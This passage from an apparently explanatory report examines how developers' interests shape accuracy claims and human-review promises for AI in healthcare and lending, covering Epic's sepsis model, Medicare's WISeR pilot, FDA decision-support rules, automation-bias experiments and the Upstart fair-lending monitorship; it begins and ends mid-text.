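- Under the definition that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for public health surveillance, 3,881 patients had sepsis and the AUC was 0.85.

A developer could truthfully report any of these figures. Epic trained the second version on the Sepsis-3 definition, which gave neither the best nor the worst AUC, so the AUCs give no sign that Epic picked the most flattering definition. But the model did best on Sepsis-3 by another measure, which gives more weight to false alarms.

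The choice of patients matters about as much. Two-thirds of the visits in the Massachusetts study were by people who went home from the emergency department. Few of them had sepsis, and the model could easily rank most of them as low risk. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The lower figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants alerts for its wards. The difference in patients also makes it harder to compare the newer studies with the 2021 one, which covered only hospitalisations.

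Evaluators also choose how early a score must come to count. An alert is of little use once a doctor has started treatment, and the first version used antibiotic orders as an input, so it may sometimes have detected the doctor's suspicion rather than the disease. Results for the second version are more reassuring but mixed. Wong and colleagues found only a small drop in AUC when they counted only scores from before clinicians had shown signs of suspecting sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found no drop under Sepsis-3 when they counted only scores from before an order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But the AUC fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis.

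Developers can also influence tests they don't run. Epic recommends disregarding scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because it found those scores unreliable in its own tests. Wong and colleagues followed this advice and so left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour. These patients made up 10% of the sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. At Michigan, the model caught 60% of the remaining cases. If the researchers had counted the excluded patients as missed, the figure would have been about 42%.

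The recommendation makes medical sense, since the model has little data in the first hour and could hardly have warned early of sepsis that was already present. But a manager who reads "60%" might assume the figure covers everyone who arrives with sepsis.

Epic could also have chosen its original definition for innocent reasons. Every hospital has billing codes, which are easy to collect, and experts still disagree about what counts as sepsis. The Michigan researchers also had to choose a definition, and academics may gain from a striking result. The published studies don't show that Epic compared definitions and kept the one that made its product look best.

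Still, an interest could affect this choice without anyone intending to mislead. A team may be more likely to re-examine its definition after a disappointing score than after a good one. Even if each revision is reasonable and the calculation has no errors, the final figure can be too favourable. Setting the definition and the patient group before anyone sees the scores would prevent this, as would letting a hospital or regulator choose them.

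### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Epic benefits indirectly from a good accuracy figure, which helps it sell software. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, is running a pilot in which the AI suppliers earn money from individual decisions. The pilot is called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Since January 2026, doctors in six states have had to either seek approval in advance for more than a dozen procedures, such as steroid injections into the spine, or face a review before Medicare pays. Medicare used to cover these procedures without advance approval.

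Six private companies use AI to assess the requests. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) pays them a percentage of the savings from requests that don't lead to a paid claim. Medicare's ordinary regional contractors are instead reimbursed for the cost of their reviews, as Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*.

CMS built in protections. A clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. CMS also adjusts payments for quality, but low scores reduce them by only 5–10%, according to a guide that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, found among the pilot records it sued for. A company could therefore earn more by denying more requests, even if it lost some quality points.

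#### What the Texas figures mean

In Texas, where Cohere Health runs the pilot, about 62% of requests were approved on first submission, rising to 84% after physician review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. Physicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests the AI left to them (22 of every 38).

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) interprets the 22 approvals among the 38 cases as reviewers reversing more than half of what the AI did not approve. If the AI was recommending denial in all 38 cases, Cohere's own physicians disagreed with it more often than they agreed. But it may only have been separating easy requests from hard ones. Texas Medical Association's *WISeR’s Texas Administrators Coordinate with TMA to Ease Transition* describes a system that flags a request, which then goes to a clinician. In that case,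 the 22 approvals would be referrals that worked as intended. Some approvals may also have come after the doctor sent in missing documents.

The figures are good evidence for keeping the human review. If CMS had let the AI's first answer stand, 22 more requests in every hundred would not have been approved. We can't tell from the figures whether the physicians were right about the remaining 16, or whether the AI was right to approve the first 62. The reviewing physicians also work for Cohere, which earns money if Medicare doesn't pay.

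Private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans approved over 92% of requests at least in part in 2024, but comparing WISeR with them is a weak test because CMS chose the WISeR procedures for being prone to waste. Appeals would be a better test, since in Texas a separate contractor, Novitas, decides them. In a letter published in June 2026, lawmakers asked what share of denials doctors appeal and what share are then overturned (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). Those figures would still leave out patients who gave up.

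#### The records and CMS's response

EFF has published the records in batches. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, announced more than 800 new pages on 27 October. These pages include letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March, and Hanson describes the letters in detail. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although its agreement required an initial decision within three. In Arizona, Zyter had sent no decision letters. CMS told Virtix Health, in Washington state, that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the programme's guidance. Innovaccer, in Ohio, missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal, and CMS threatened to withhold payment.

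Genzeon accepted "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a late start and said the technical faults had not affected clinical review. The release contains no written replies from the other two.

CMS had not publicly answered the October release when Hanson asked it for comment. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) quotes the agency's standing position that "appropriately licensed clinicians" determine all recommendations not to pay. EFF objects that the public can't tell whether these clinicians have enough time and authority to overrule the software. A CMS spokesman had also said in June that poor performance would lead to corrective action. The letters support that statement, because CMS did press the companies to improve.

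EFF campaigns for legal limits on automated decisions, so it too has an interest in which records it emphasises. But readers can check its quotations against the documents, some of which don't fit a simple story about greed. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished and not fully tested, and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. This statement went against the company's interest, because it admitted a failure to its customer and gave up payments it could have earned from denials.

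Other records are more consistent with the financial motive. Virtix denied more requests than it approved in the pilot's first three months, and two companies together denied over 20,000 requests. But high denial rates could also come from strict rules, incomplete paperwork or requests for procedures the patients didn't need. The letters Hanson describes don't establish that anyone lost necessary care.

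Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett measured the pilot's effect on treatment in an October 2026 paper in *JAMA*, which Levin-Scherz (2026) summarises in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*. In the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% relative to other states, and the other targeted procedures fell by about 20%. Use of procedures that CMS had planned to include but then left out did not change significantly, so the pilot probably caused the drop. The effect weakened in the second quarter. The data could not show whether the procedures patients did not receive would have been wasteful, so it is unknown whether the companies denied too much.

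Despite these records, the public still has no accuracy figure for the WISeR software that could be compared with an independent measurement. EFF asked CMS for any tests of accuracy and bias, and said in September that important questions about the AI systems remained unanswered.

### Evidence from drugs and medical devices

Epic and WISeR are two cases, and a bias in one direction is easier to see across many products. Medical researchers have studied such bias for decades. Goldman's example of cancer-drug research compared one group of reports. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, brought together 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results for effectiveness and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions.

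Poor methods didn't explain the difference, at least as measured by reviewers' standard checks. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of these checks, and better on *blinding* (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment). The difference could come from choices that the checks don't cover well, such as which rival treatment to compare with, at what dose, and which outcome to count. Epic's sepsis definition was a choice of this kind. As with the cancer drugs, companies may also have chosen to study products they expected to succeed.

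The review also found that sponsored studies' conclusions agreed with their own results less often than other studies' conclusions did. This is harder to explain by sponsors choosing good products to test, because it concerns how researchers described results they already had. It gives some support to the idea that buyers should rely more on a developer's measurements than on its advice. The review covered drugs and medical devices in general, so buyers can't use its percentages to calculate how much to discount claims about AI products.

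A more basic problem with AI devices is that there is often little evidence to check. *Not All AI Health Tools with Regulatory Authorization Are Clinically Validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) examined 521 AI devices authorised by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and found no published clinical validation for 226 of them. Most AI devices reach the US market after the developer shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which often requires no new trial on patients.

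In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Patel and colleagues found that 60 of the 950 devices the FDA had authorised by November 2024 accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were concentrated among devices with no reported clinical validation and among those made by publicly traded companies.

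Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors to launch quickly might explain the link between listed companies and recalls. That would be a conflict of interest, but listed companies may also sell more units and have larger departments for finding and reporting faults, both of which would lead to more recalls. Recalls are also a poor measure of accuracy, because some concern faults unrelated to the AI, and a device that misses cases without anyone noticing may never be recalled. The figures also leave out many prediction tools built into hospital record systems, which the FDA does not review as devices.

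To tell whether developers' interest or honest error explains inaccurate claims, researchers would need to compare developers' figures with independent measurements for many products, using the same definitions and similar patients. They would also have to include products that did well, since disappointing results may be easier to publish. If developers' figures were too high about as often as too low, their interest would probably be having little effect. One comparison of Epic's sepsis model found it less accurate than the company claimed, while another roughly confirmed the company's figures.

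A hospital can correct for a measured gap between claimed and actual accuracy without knowing its cause. If one alert in eight is right, the hospital needs the same number of nurses to respond whether Epic was optimistic or simply used the billing codes it had. The cause matters more when a hospital buys a product that nobody outside the company has tested. A developer that overstated its last product's accuracy to win sales has the same reason to overstate the next one's, whereas an honest error is weak evidence about the next product.

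## When a promise of human review reduces regulation

US law lets developers of some medical software avoid device regulation by designing and labelling the software so that a doctor can check its recommendations. This saves the developer the cost and delay of an FDA review, but if doctors check less carefully than the law assumes, patients lose the protection of that review and get a weak substitute. A developer can therefore benefit from recommending human supervision. Regulators have less reason to be suspicious of that advice, because recommending too much supervision looks like a safer mistake than overstating a product's accuracy.

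### The four criteria

The FDA has long regulated software that helps to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. In December 2016 Congress exempted some *clinical decision support* software, which gives medical staff information or recommendations about patients. The exemption is part of the 21st Century Cures Act, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on it. Software qualifies only if it meets all four criteria:

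1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns and signals from equipment that monitors the body. A program that reads X-rays fails, but one that uses the radiologist's written findings can pass.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. Software that advises patients directly fails.
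4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software when they diagnose or treat a patient.

All four depend on the software's intended purpose, which the developer describes in its labelling. The fourth is worded especially cautiously, requiring that it be "not the intent" that the professional "rely primarily" on a recommendation.

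According to *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript from the consultancy Innolitics, the FDA recommends that developers meet this criterion by explaining in plain language what the software is for, which patients it suits, what information it needs, how the algorithm works and how well it did in clinical studies. The software should also point out missing or unexpected patient data. Developers can take a different approach if it also makes independent review possible.

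Seeing the information behind a program's recommendation can be useful. Suppose a program recommends an antibiotic and lists the symptoms and earlier prescriptions it based the choice on. A doctor who has just heard from the patient about a bad reaction to that drug will see that the reaction isn't listed, and can prescribe something else.

But a developer can meet the criterion by making review possible. It doesn't routinely have to show that doctors do the review, or that they catch mistakes when they do. According to the guidance, some developers may need to test how people use their product. At a public briefing in March 2026, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said the agency had no specific recommendations on how to design these tests. The agency may ask for the results if it doubts that a product meets the criterion.

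Reviewing recommendations also does little for patients for whom the software makes none. The FDA considers it a form of automation bias when staff fail to act because the software didn't prompt them. Epic's first sepsis model never flagged many patients with sepsis at Michigan, and reviewing its alerts would not have helped a doctor find them, however well Epic had explained those alerts.

### What changed in January 2026

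The FDA issued its revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it later that month. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, presented it as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation". The four criteria are in the statute and stayed the same, but the agency began applying them more leniently.

The largest change concerns software that gives a single answer. Under the 2022 guidance, a program had to offer a list of options to meet the third criterion, and one that gave a single diagnosis or a risk score was a device. A single answer still fails the criterion, but the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA calls this policy *enforcement discretion*. Its examples include a program that recommends a particular antibiotic and another that estimates a patient's risk of dying within a year of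 a lung transplant.

There was a reasonable case for the change. The law firm Covington points out that the old policy seemed to require a list even when medicine offered only one sensible choice, and adding bad options to a list doesn't make it safer. But the FDA hasn't defined "clinically appropriate", so each developer has to decide whether its own product qualifies. A single answer may also be harder to review than a list, because the doctor has to think of the alternatives without help.

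The new guidance also accepts less detailed explanations. Developers can summarise their methods at a level that suits the user, and the FDA advises them to put the most important information first. Doctors are more likely to read a short explanation than a long one, but a short one also lets a company keep more of its method secret and leaves the doctor with less to check.

Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, welcome the lighter disclosure but question whether the agency has to some extent put innovation ahead of patient safety. They note that risk scores and likely diagnoses can endanger patients if nobody has properly validated the software. Their criticism deserves some extra weight because they advise companies on these rules, and such companies generally benefit from leniency. They also observe that the FDA could withdraw its enforcement discretion,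 since it still holds that single-answer software fails the third criterion.

The FDA still treats software for urgent decisions as a device. It used to consider urgency mainly under the third criterion but now emphasises the fourth, reasoning that a doctor who must act immediately has no time to review the basis for a recommendation. Its list of devices therefore includes software that raises an alarm when it detects sepsis or a stroke.

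But the guidance doesn't define "time-critical". A program that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours is a device, but the official at the March briefing said that some predictions of harm within 24 hours could meet the fourth criterion. Use in intensive care doesn't determine whether a program is time-critical either. The developer of a borderline product has to judge for itself, and it saves money if it decides that doctors will have enough time for review.

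### One program, two descriptions

Suppose a company has a program that estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The company could offer it to family doctors to plan preventive care, or to emergency departments to decide whom to treat first. The FDA's guidance gives a similar pair of examples, and the table below applies its reasoning to this invented product.

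| Criterion | Described as preventive care: a ranked list of options for the doctor to consider | Described as emergency care: the patient's risk of a heart attack in the next 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | Meets it | Meets it |
| 2. Medical information | Meets it | Meets it |
| 3. Recommendations to a professional | Meets it, because the doctor gets options | Fails, because the output is a single prediction |
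| 4. Independent review | Meets it if the doctor can see the basis for each option | Fails, because the doctor has too little time |
| Result | Exempt | Device |

If the company removed the list from the first version and showed only a long-term risk score, the software would fail the third criterion. The FDA would still not intend to enforce the device rules, as long as a single score was clinically appropriate.

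Regulating the two uses differently makes sense because there is less time to correct a mistake in an emergency. But both versions could use the same calculation. An emergency doctor with access to the preventive version might use its score on a busy night to decide who can wait. An urgent decision about a patient would then depend on software that the FDA had never reviewed.

The developer is the first to decide which description applies. It can ask the FDA for a ruling, or for a meeting to discuss the criteria, but it doesn't have to. Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) explains that a developer that concludes its software is exempt can sell it without FDA review. The FDA can disagree later, but it must first learn about the product. Until then, the main outside check is the hospital or clinic that buys the software.

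Buyers may soon have less information for this job. A federal rule finalised in late 2023 required developers of certified health-record systems to disclose 31 facts about the AI tools they supply, including how the tools were validated. It covered exempt software as well as devices. In January 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed to remove the requirement, saying it had not been shown to be clinically useful. Michael Craige, a company founder, objects in The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* that the disclosures were mainly meant for the hospital staff who compare and monitor products. Without the disclosures, each hospital would have to investigate every algorithm for itself.

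### How well do people check automated advice?

The FDA accepts that people rely too much on automated suggestions and expects them to do so more when they are in a hurry, but it offers little evidence for this. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a note by the law firm Cooley, points out that the agency cites only a 2004 article from an aerospace institute, although doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work. More recent experiments have tested over-reliance directly.

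Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a course on using AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT as well as ordinary medical references. Half the doctors received recommendations with no deliberate errors, while the other half received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

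Graders who didn't know which doctors had seen the errors then scored each doctor's diagnostic reasoning. The doctors with sound advice averaged 85%, and those with partly flawed advice averaged 73%. The first group's leading diagnosis was correct in about 91% of cases, compared with 76% in the second.

These averages combine cases where the advice was sound with cases where it was wrong. If the second group also got 91% right when the advice was sound, it must have got about 61% right when the advice was wrong, because the average of 91 and 61 is 76. On that assumption, the doctors still reached the correct diagnosis in most cases where the advice was wrong, so human review has some value. But they got about four in ten of those cases wrong, compared with one in ten when the advice was sound, even though they had relevant training and could consult other references.

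The trial was small and used written cases instead of real patients. It had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice was worse than no advice. Half the recommendations in the second group were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. Doctors might become more suspicious of a program that is so often wrong, and less careful with one that has been right for months. If so, they would catch a smaller share of errors from a good product than the trial suggests.

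In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, with and without advice from an AI system. The advice improved the experts' performance overall, but it also produced a 7% rate of automation bias, meaning that wrong advice overturned an assessment that had been correct. Time pressure didn't make such reversals more common, although it seemed to make the resulting errors more serious.

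This result only partly supports the FDA's concern about urgent decisions. It also gives developers a fair argument that a tool can improve care even if people sometimes make mistakes by following it. Software that analyses such images would count as a device under FDA rules anyway, so the result may not apply to the text-based tools that are usually candidates for exemption.

A larger experiment outside medicine suggests that people also review AI suggestions less carefully when disagreeing takes extra work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task. Those who had to correct any error they flagged engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. Doctors often face extra work when they disagree too, such as ordering another test or writing down their reasons for departing from a recommendation.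 The experiment also found that people who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than people who liked it.

A little arithmetic shows why the quality of review matters for the exemption. Let e be the share of the software's recommendations that are wrong, and c the share of those errors that reviewers catch:

share of recommendations that are wrong and get past review = e × (1 − c)

Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong. If doctors catch 90% of the errors, 5 get through. If they catch 60%, 20 get through. In both cases the software is the same, and the developer can truthfully write that a doctor reviews every recommendation.

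The exemption therefore relies on c being high, but developers don't have to measure it. They could use Qazi and colleagues' method of planting errors among the software's recommendations and counting how many typical users notice. Publishing a low figure would go against a developer's interest, and a developer that didn't run the test could keep promising human review without knowing how well it catches errors.

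### Generative AI and the question of who answers for it

Doctors may find it harder to review advice from *generative AI*, which produces new text or images. It can answer the same question differently at different times and give a fluent explanation for a wrong answer. Even so, the official at the FDA's March briefing confirmed that software built on a large language model may meet the fourth criterion if it lets a professional review the basis for its recommendations. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market in September 2026 used generative AI "in a regulated way".

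On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate such devices. The agency's web page for the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* stresses that the paper is a request for comments and changes no policy. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, describes its main ideas. The FDA would judge a product's risk on two scales. One measures how independently the software acts, with four steps:

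- giving information without directing anyone's actions
- directing someone to act
- taking action under a professional's supervision
- acting autonomously

The other scale measures how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

The FDA is also considering tests modelled loosely on the way doctors train and qualify. A developer would first measure the software's medical knowledge and safety on standard test sets. The developer would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for instance by having clinicians judge the software's output or by running the software alongside normal care without letting it affect patients. Monitoring would continue after the product went on sale. Such tests would give the FDA direct evidence about the software, so less would depend on a reviewer catching its mistakes.

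However, the scale of independence could recreate the exemption's incentive, because a developer can move its product down the scale by describing it as supervised, whether or not the supervisor has time to do the job. The FDA seems alert to the simplest version of this problem. It acknowledges that an instruction is still an instruction after a developer adds a line such as "talk to your doctor". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce agrees in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026).

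The Chamber, whose members include device manufacturers, wants the FDA to consider any human reviewer and that person's qualifications when it judges the consequences of an error. It also warns that manufacturers may describe similar devices differently without clear criteria, and that sharp boundaries between categories could lead them to "design around category boundaries rather than around actual risk". The Chamber is arguing for requirements that rise gradually with risk, which its members would probably prefer, but its warning is still a useful admission from industry that developers respond to how rules classify their products.

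The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Some came from groups representing health care providers, Vaidya reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026). These groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the tools' safety and performance, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate the tools.

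Providers have an interest here too, because they don't want to be blamed or have to pay for a program's mistakes. But if they are right that doctors are poorly equipped to evaluate a tool, then doctors' independent review may not be enough to justify exempting it from regulation.

Developers also have a strong argument. A clinician can examine and question the patient, and so learn things that never reach the record. Few people would want a program to overrule that clinician, and the Chamber calls for clinician oversight to be central to the rules in its comments. A developer that had to answer for every outcome would also have to answer for decisions by people it doesn't train or employ. It might withdraw a helpful product, or add so many warnings that doctors stopped reading them.

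Both sides can be right because they are talking about different kinds of error. A doctor is well placed to notice that a recommendation doesn't suit a particular patient, but can't tell from a few dozen patients that a program misses one case in three or does worse on older women. A developer can measure this across thousands of records. The doctor can therefore keep the final judgement while the developer remains answerable for how often the software is wrong. Regulators could also require the developer to show how often doctors notice the errors, since its exemption depends on their doing so.

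## Who decides whether a credit model is good enough?

US bank regulators have long told banks to do their own checks on the models they buy. A large bank is better able to do this than a busy doctor, because it employs statisticians, records which borrowers repaid, and loses money if a model is too optimistic. But it learns little about the people it turned down, who suffer most of the harm if a model wrongly rejects them.

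### Effective challenge

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on banks' use of models. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number. Its guiding principle was *effective challenge*, which the Federal Reserve defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and get the model changed.

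Effective challenge of a credit model requires reviewers with the right incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of loans the bank makes has little reason to find fault with a model that approves many of them. A reviewer who can't follow the mathematics will miss the faults, and a reviewer managers can ignore won't get them fixed.

The principle also applied to models that banks bought. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new rules, regulators expected a bank to obtain evidence from the vendor of how it had developed the model, validate the model independently, and plan for disruptions at the vendor. They also expected the bank to review each model at least once a year. A bank therefore could not rely on the vendor's accuracy figures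 alone. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires most deployers to follow the developer's instructions.

### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter document, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still calls for effective challenge by reviewers with expertise, independence and enough standing to force changes. It also still calls for banks to validate vendors' models, using their own staff or outsiders. Banks should understand how a bought model works and what data the vendor used, and keep comparing its predictions with what borrowers did. The agencies acknowledge that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but say the same principles apply.

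The new guidance is less specific about how to do this. It sets no timetable for validation and, as Sullivan & Cromwell note, doesn't explicitly require a contingency plan for vendors' models. It also says that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is rather than on how the bank organises its staff. That is partly true, but a reviewer who reports to the manager launching the product may find it hard to be rigorous.

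The agencies also state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The 2011 guidance wasn't formally binding either, but it referred repeatedly to "supervisory expectations", and banks couldn't be sure how examiners would treat a departure from it. A footnote to the new text still allows supervisors to act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

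There is a good case for more flexibility. A model that forecasts demand for cash machines doesn't need the same yearly review as one that prices every mortgage, and a bank that checks its models badly may lose its own money. But when a bank's reviewers ask a reluctant vendor or their own managers for evidence, the argument that examiners expect to see it is now weaker than it once was.

The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it may also be relevant to smaller ones that rely heavily on complex models. Small banks probably have fewer specialists and less bargaining power with vendors, so they may be the least able to challenge a model they bought without a regulator's support.

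The guidance excludes generative AI and *agentic* AI, which can carry out tasks with some independence, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers other machine-learning models, including most of those that score borrowers. A bank that asked a chatbot to assess loan applications would have to rely on its general risk controls and the developer's terms, such as Anthropic's rule that a qualified person must review the recommendation. The OCC bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), says the agencies plan to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

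Even a bank that follows the guidance closely may not protect borrowers. The agencies define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" from using models. If a model turns down a thousand people who would have repaid, the bank loses some profit but may never discover the error. Checks for such errors have mostly been left to discrimination law.

### The Upstart monitorship

Outsiders seldom see how anyone checks a real credit model for discrimination. One exception is Upstart's machine learning model, which assesses applicants for consumer loans on behalf of banks and investors. The company launched its platform in 2014, saying that unconventional data, including applicants' education, would help it approve people with short credit histories.

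In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that similar applicants paid more for Upstart loans if they had attended colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this. After talks with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights organisation, Upstart agreed that December to let an outside monitor test its model.

#### The terms

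The NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) required Upstart to hire a monitor and pay its costs, up to $1.75 million. The three parties chose the law firm Relman Colfax, which worked with two firms of data specialists, Sentrana and BLDS. Being paid by the company it was evaluating gave the monitor a conflict of interest, as happens when developers of frontier models pay their evaluators. To limit this conflict, the agreement did not allow the payment to depend on the findings. Upstart could dismiss the monitor only for good cause, and all three parties would then have to agree on a replacement.

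Upstart had to provide the data and documents the monitor needed for its tests. It could keep its source code and other sensitive technical details secret unless the monitor decided it reasonably needed them. All three parties could comment on draft reports. The monitor had the final say on the text but could not publish Upstart's specific test results or commercial secrets. The public reports therefore show whether a gap in approvals passed a threshold, but not the size of the gap.

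Upstart promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations within a commercially reasonable time. In return, the two groups promised not to sue it for lending discrimination while the agreement lasted. But all sides agreed not to enforce the agreement in court, except for its confidentiality terms. The monitor had no power to compel changes, but if Upstart refused a recommendation, the groups could end the agreement and regain their right to sue.

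#### What the monitor tested

The monitor published four reports:

- April 2021: the history of the dispute and the relevant law
- November 2021: its methods and first results
- September 2022: further tests and a search for a fairer model
- March 2024: the changes Upstart had made and the remaining disagreement

Some of the tests looked for *close proxies*, variables that are useful to the model solely or largely because they reveal something like an applicant's race. A lender that used such a variable could be discriminating by race without asking about it. The monitor found no evidence of close proxies for race, national origin, sex or age. Some variables did reveal whether an applicant was 62 or older, but they didn't seem to be useful mainly for that reason. But the tests examined variables one at a time, and a machine-learning model can combine several harmless ones into a proxy. The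 monitor therefore couldn't rule out proxies, according to Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024).

Other tests looked for *disparate impact*, which occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. Under the traditional legal test, a model with a disparate impact is lawful only if it serves a legitimate business need and no less discriminatory alternative would serve that need. The monitor measured the impact on approvals with the *adverse impact ratio*:

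adverse impact ratio = approval rate for the protected group / approval rate for the comparison group

If a lender approves 42% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, the ratio of the two approval rates is 0.84. The monitor considered a disparity large enough to matter if the ratio was below 0.90. The ratio for Black applicants was below that level in every period the monitor examined. Women and Hispanic applicants were also at a disadvantage in some periods, but their ratios stayed above 0.90.

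Under the monitor's method, a ratio below 0.90 was a reason to look for an alternative. The monitor did not treat the gap as proof of illegal discrimination. It had deliberately not adjusted for differences in creditworthiness, and it said such gaps were not unusual in credit models.

Before testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores and grouped them by graduates' incomes instead, with an adjustment for colleges where most students came from one racial group. Later it adopted the 0.90 threshold and the monitor's test for proxies. It also extended its testing for disparate impact before each update to the model. The agreement achieved a good deal even without a way to enforce it.

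### The dispute over a fairer model

To find alternatives, the monitor, Relman Colfax, removed different combinations of variables from Upstart's model, adjusted its settings and retrained it. Many of the resulting models were too inaccurate or no fairer. The monitor's September 2022 report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model*, focuses on two, Model 2 and Model 4, that raised approval rates for Black applicants.

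The report measures their accuracy with Upstart's own error score, where lower is better. The score covers predictions of both default and early repayment, because investors lose interest income when a borrower repays early. The exact formula is confidential.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Adverse impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher, and at least 0.90 |
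| Loan offers accepted | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but not Model 4. Upstart objected that the monitor's standard would reduce its models' accuracy too much. It said that a bank might tolerate a small loss of accuracy, but that Upstart's business depended on the most accurate predictions possible, because lenders and investors would take their money elsewhere if loans did worse than expected.

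Upstart's financial interest in this was mixed. It earns a fee for each accepted loan, so both alternatives would have increased its income at first. Its partners would have borne the direct loss, but Upstart would have lost income later if they had left. The profit figures depend on the existing model's predictions being exactly right. The monitor had evidence that the model predicted too many defaults. If it did, the extra borrowers might have been more profitable than the figures imply.

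#### Two ways to compare the models

Much of the dispute was about how to tell whether an alternative model is accurate enough. Upstart tested both models on the same groups of past loans and measured the difference between their scores. The monitor replied that any model would score somewhat differently on another set of loans, so it asked whether the alternative's average score fell within the plausible range for the existing model's average.

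The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose a lender's current model approves 42% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants. An alternative would approve 44% and 50%, which would raise the ratio from 0.84 to 0.88. The lender tests both models on five batches of past loans:

| Batch | Current model's error | Alternative's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 485 | +5 |
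| 2 | 510 | 514 | +4 |
| 3 | 495 | 501 | +6 |
| 4 | 525 | 530 | +5 |
| 5 | 490 | 495 | +5 |
| Average | 500 | 505 | +5 |

Under Upstart's approach, the last column matters most. The alternative did worse on every batch, by almost the same amount each time. This is very unlikely to be due to chance, so a rule that rejects any alternative with a reliably higher error would reject this one.

The monitor would look at how much the current model's error varies between batches. The standard deviation of its five scores is about 17.7, so the *standard error*, a measure of the uncertainty in their average, is:

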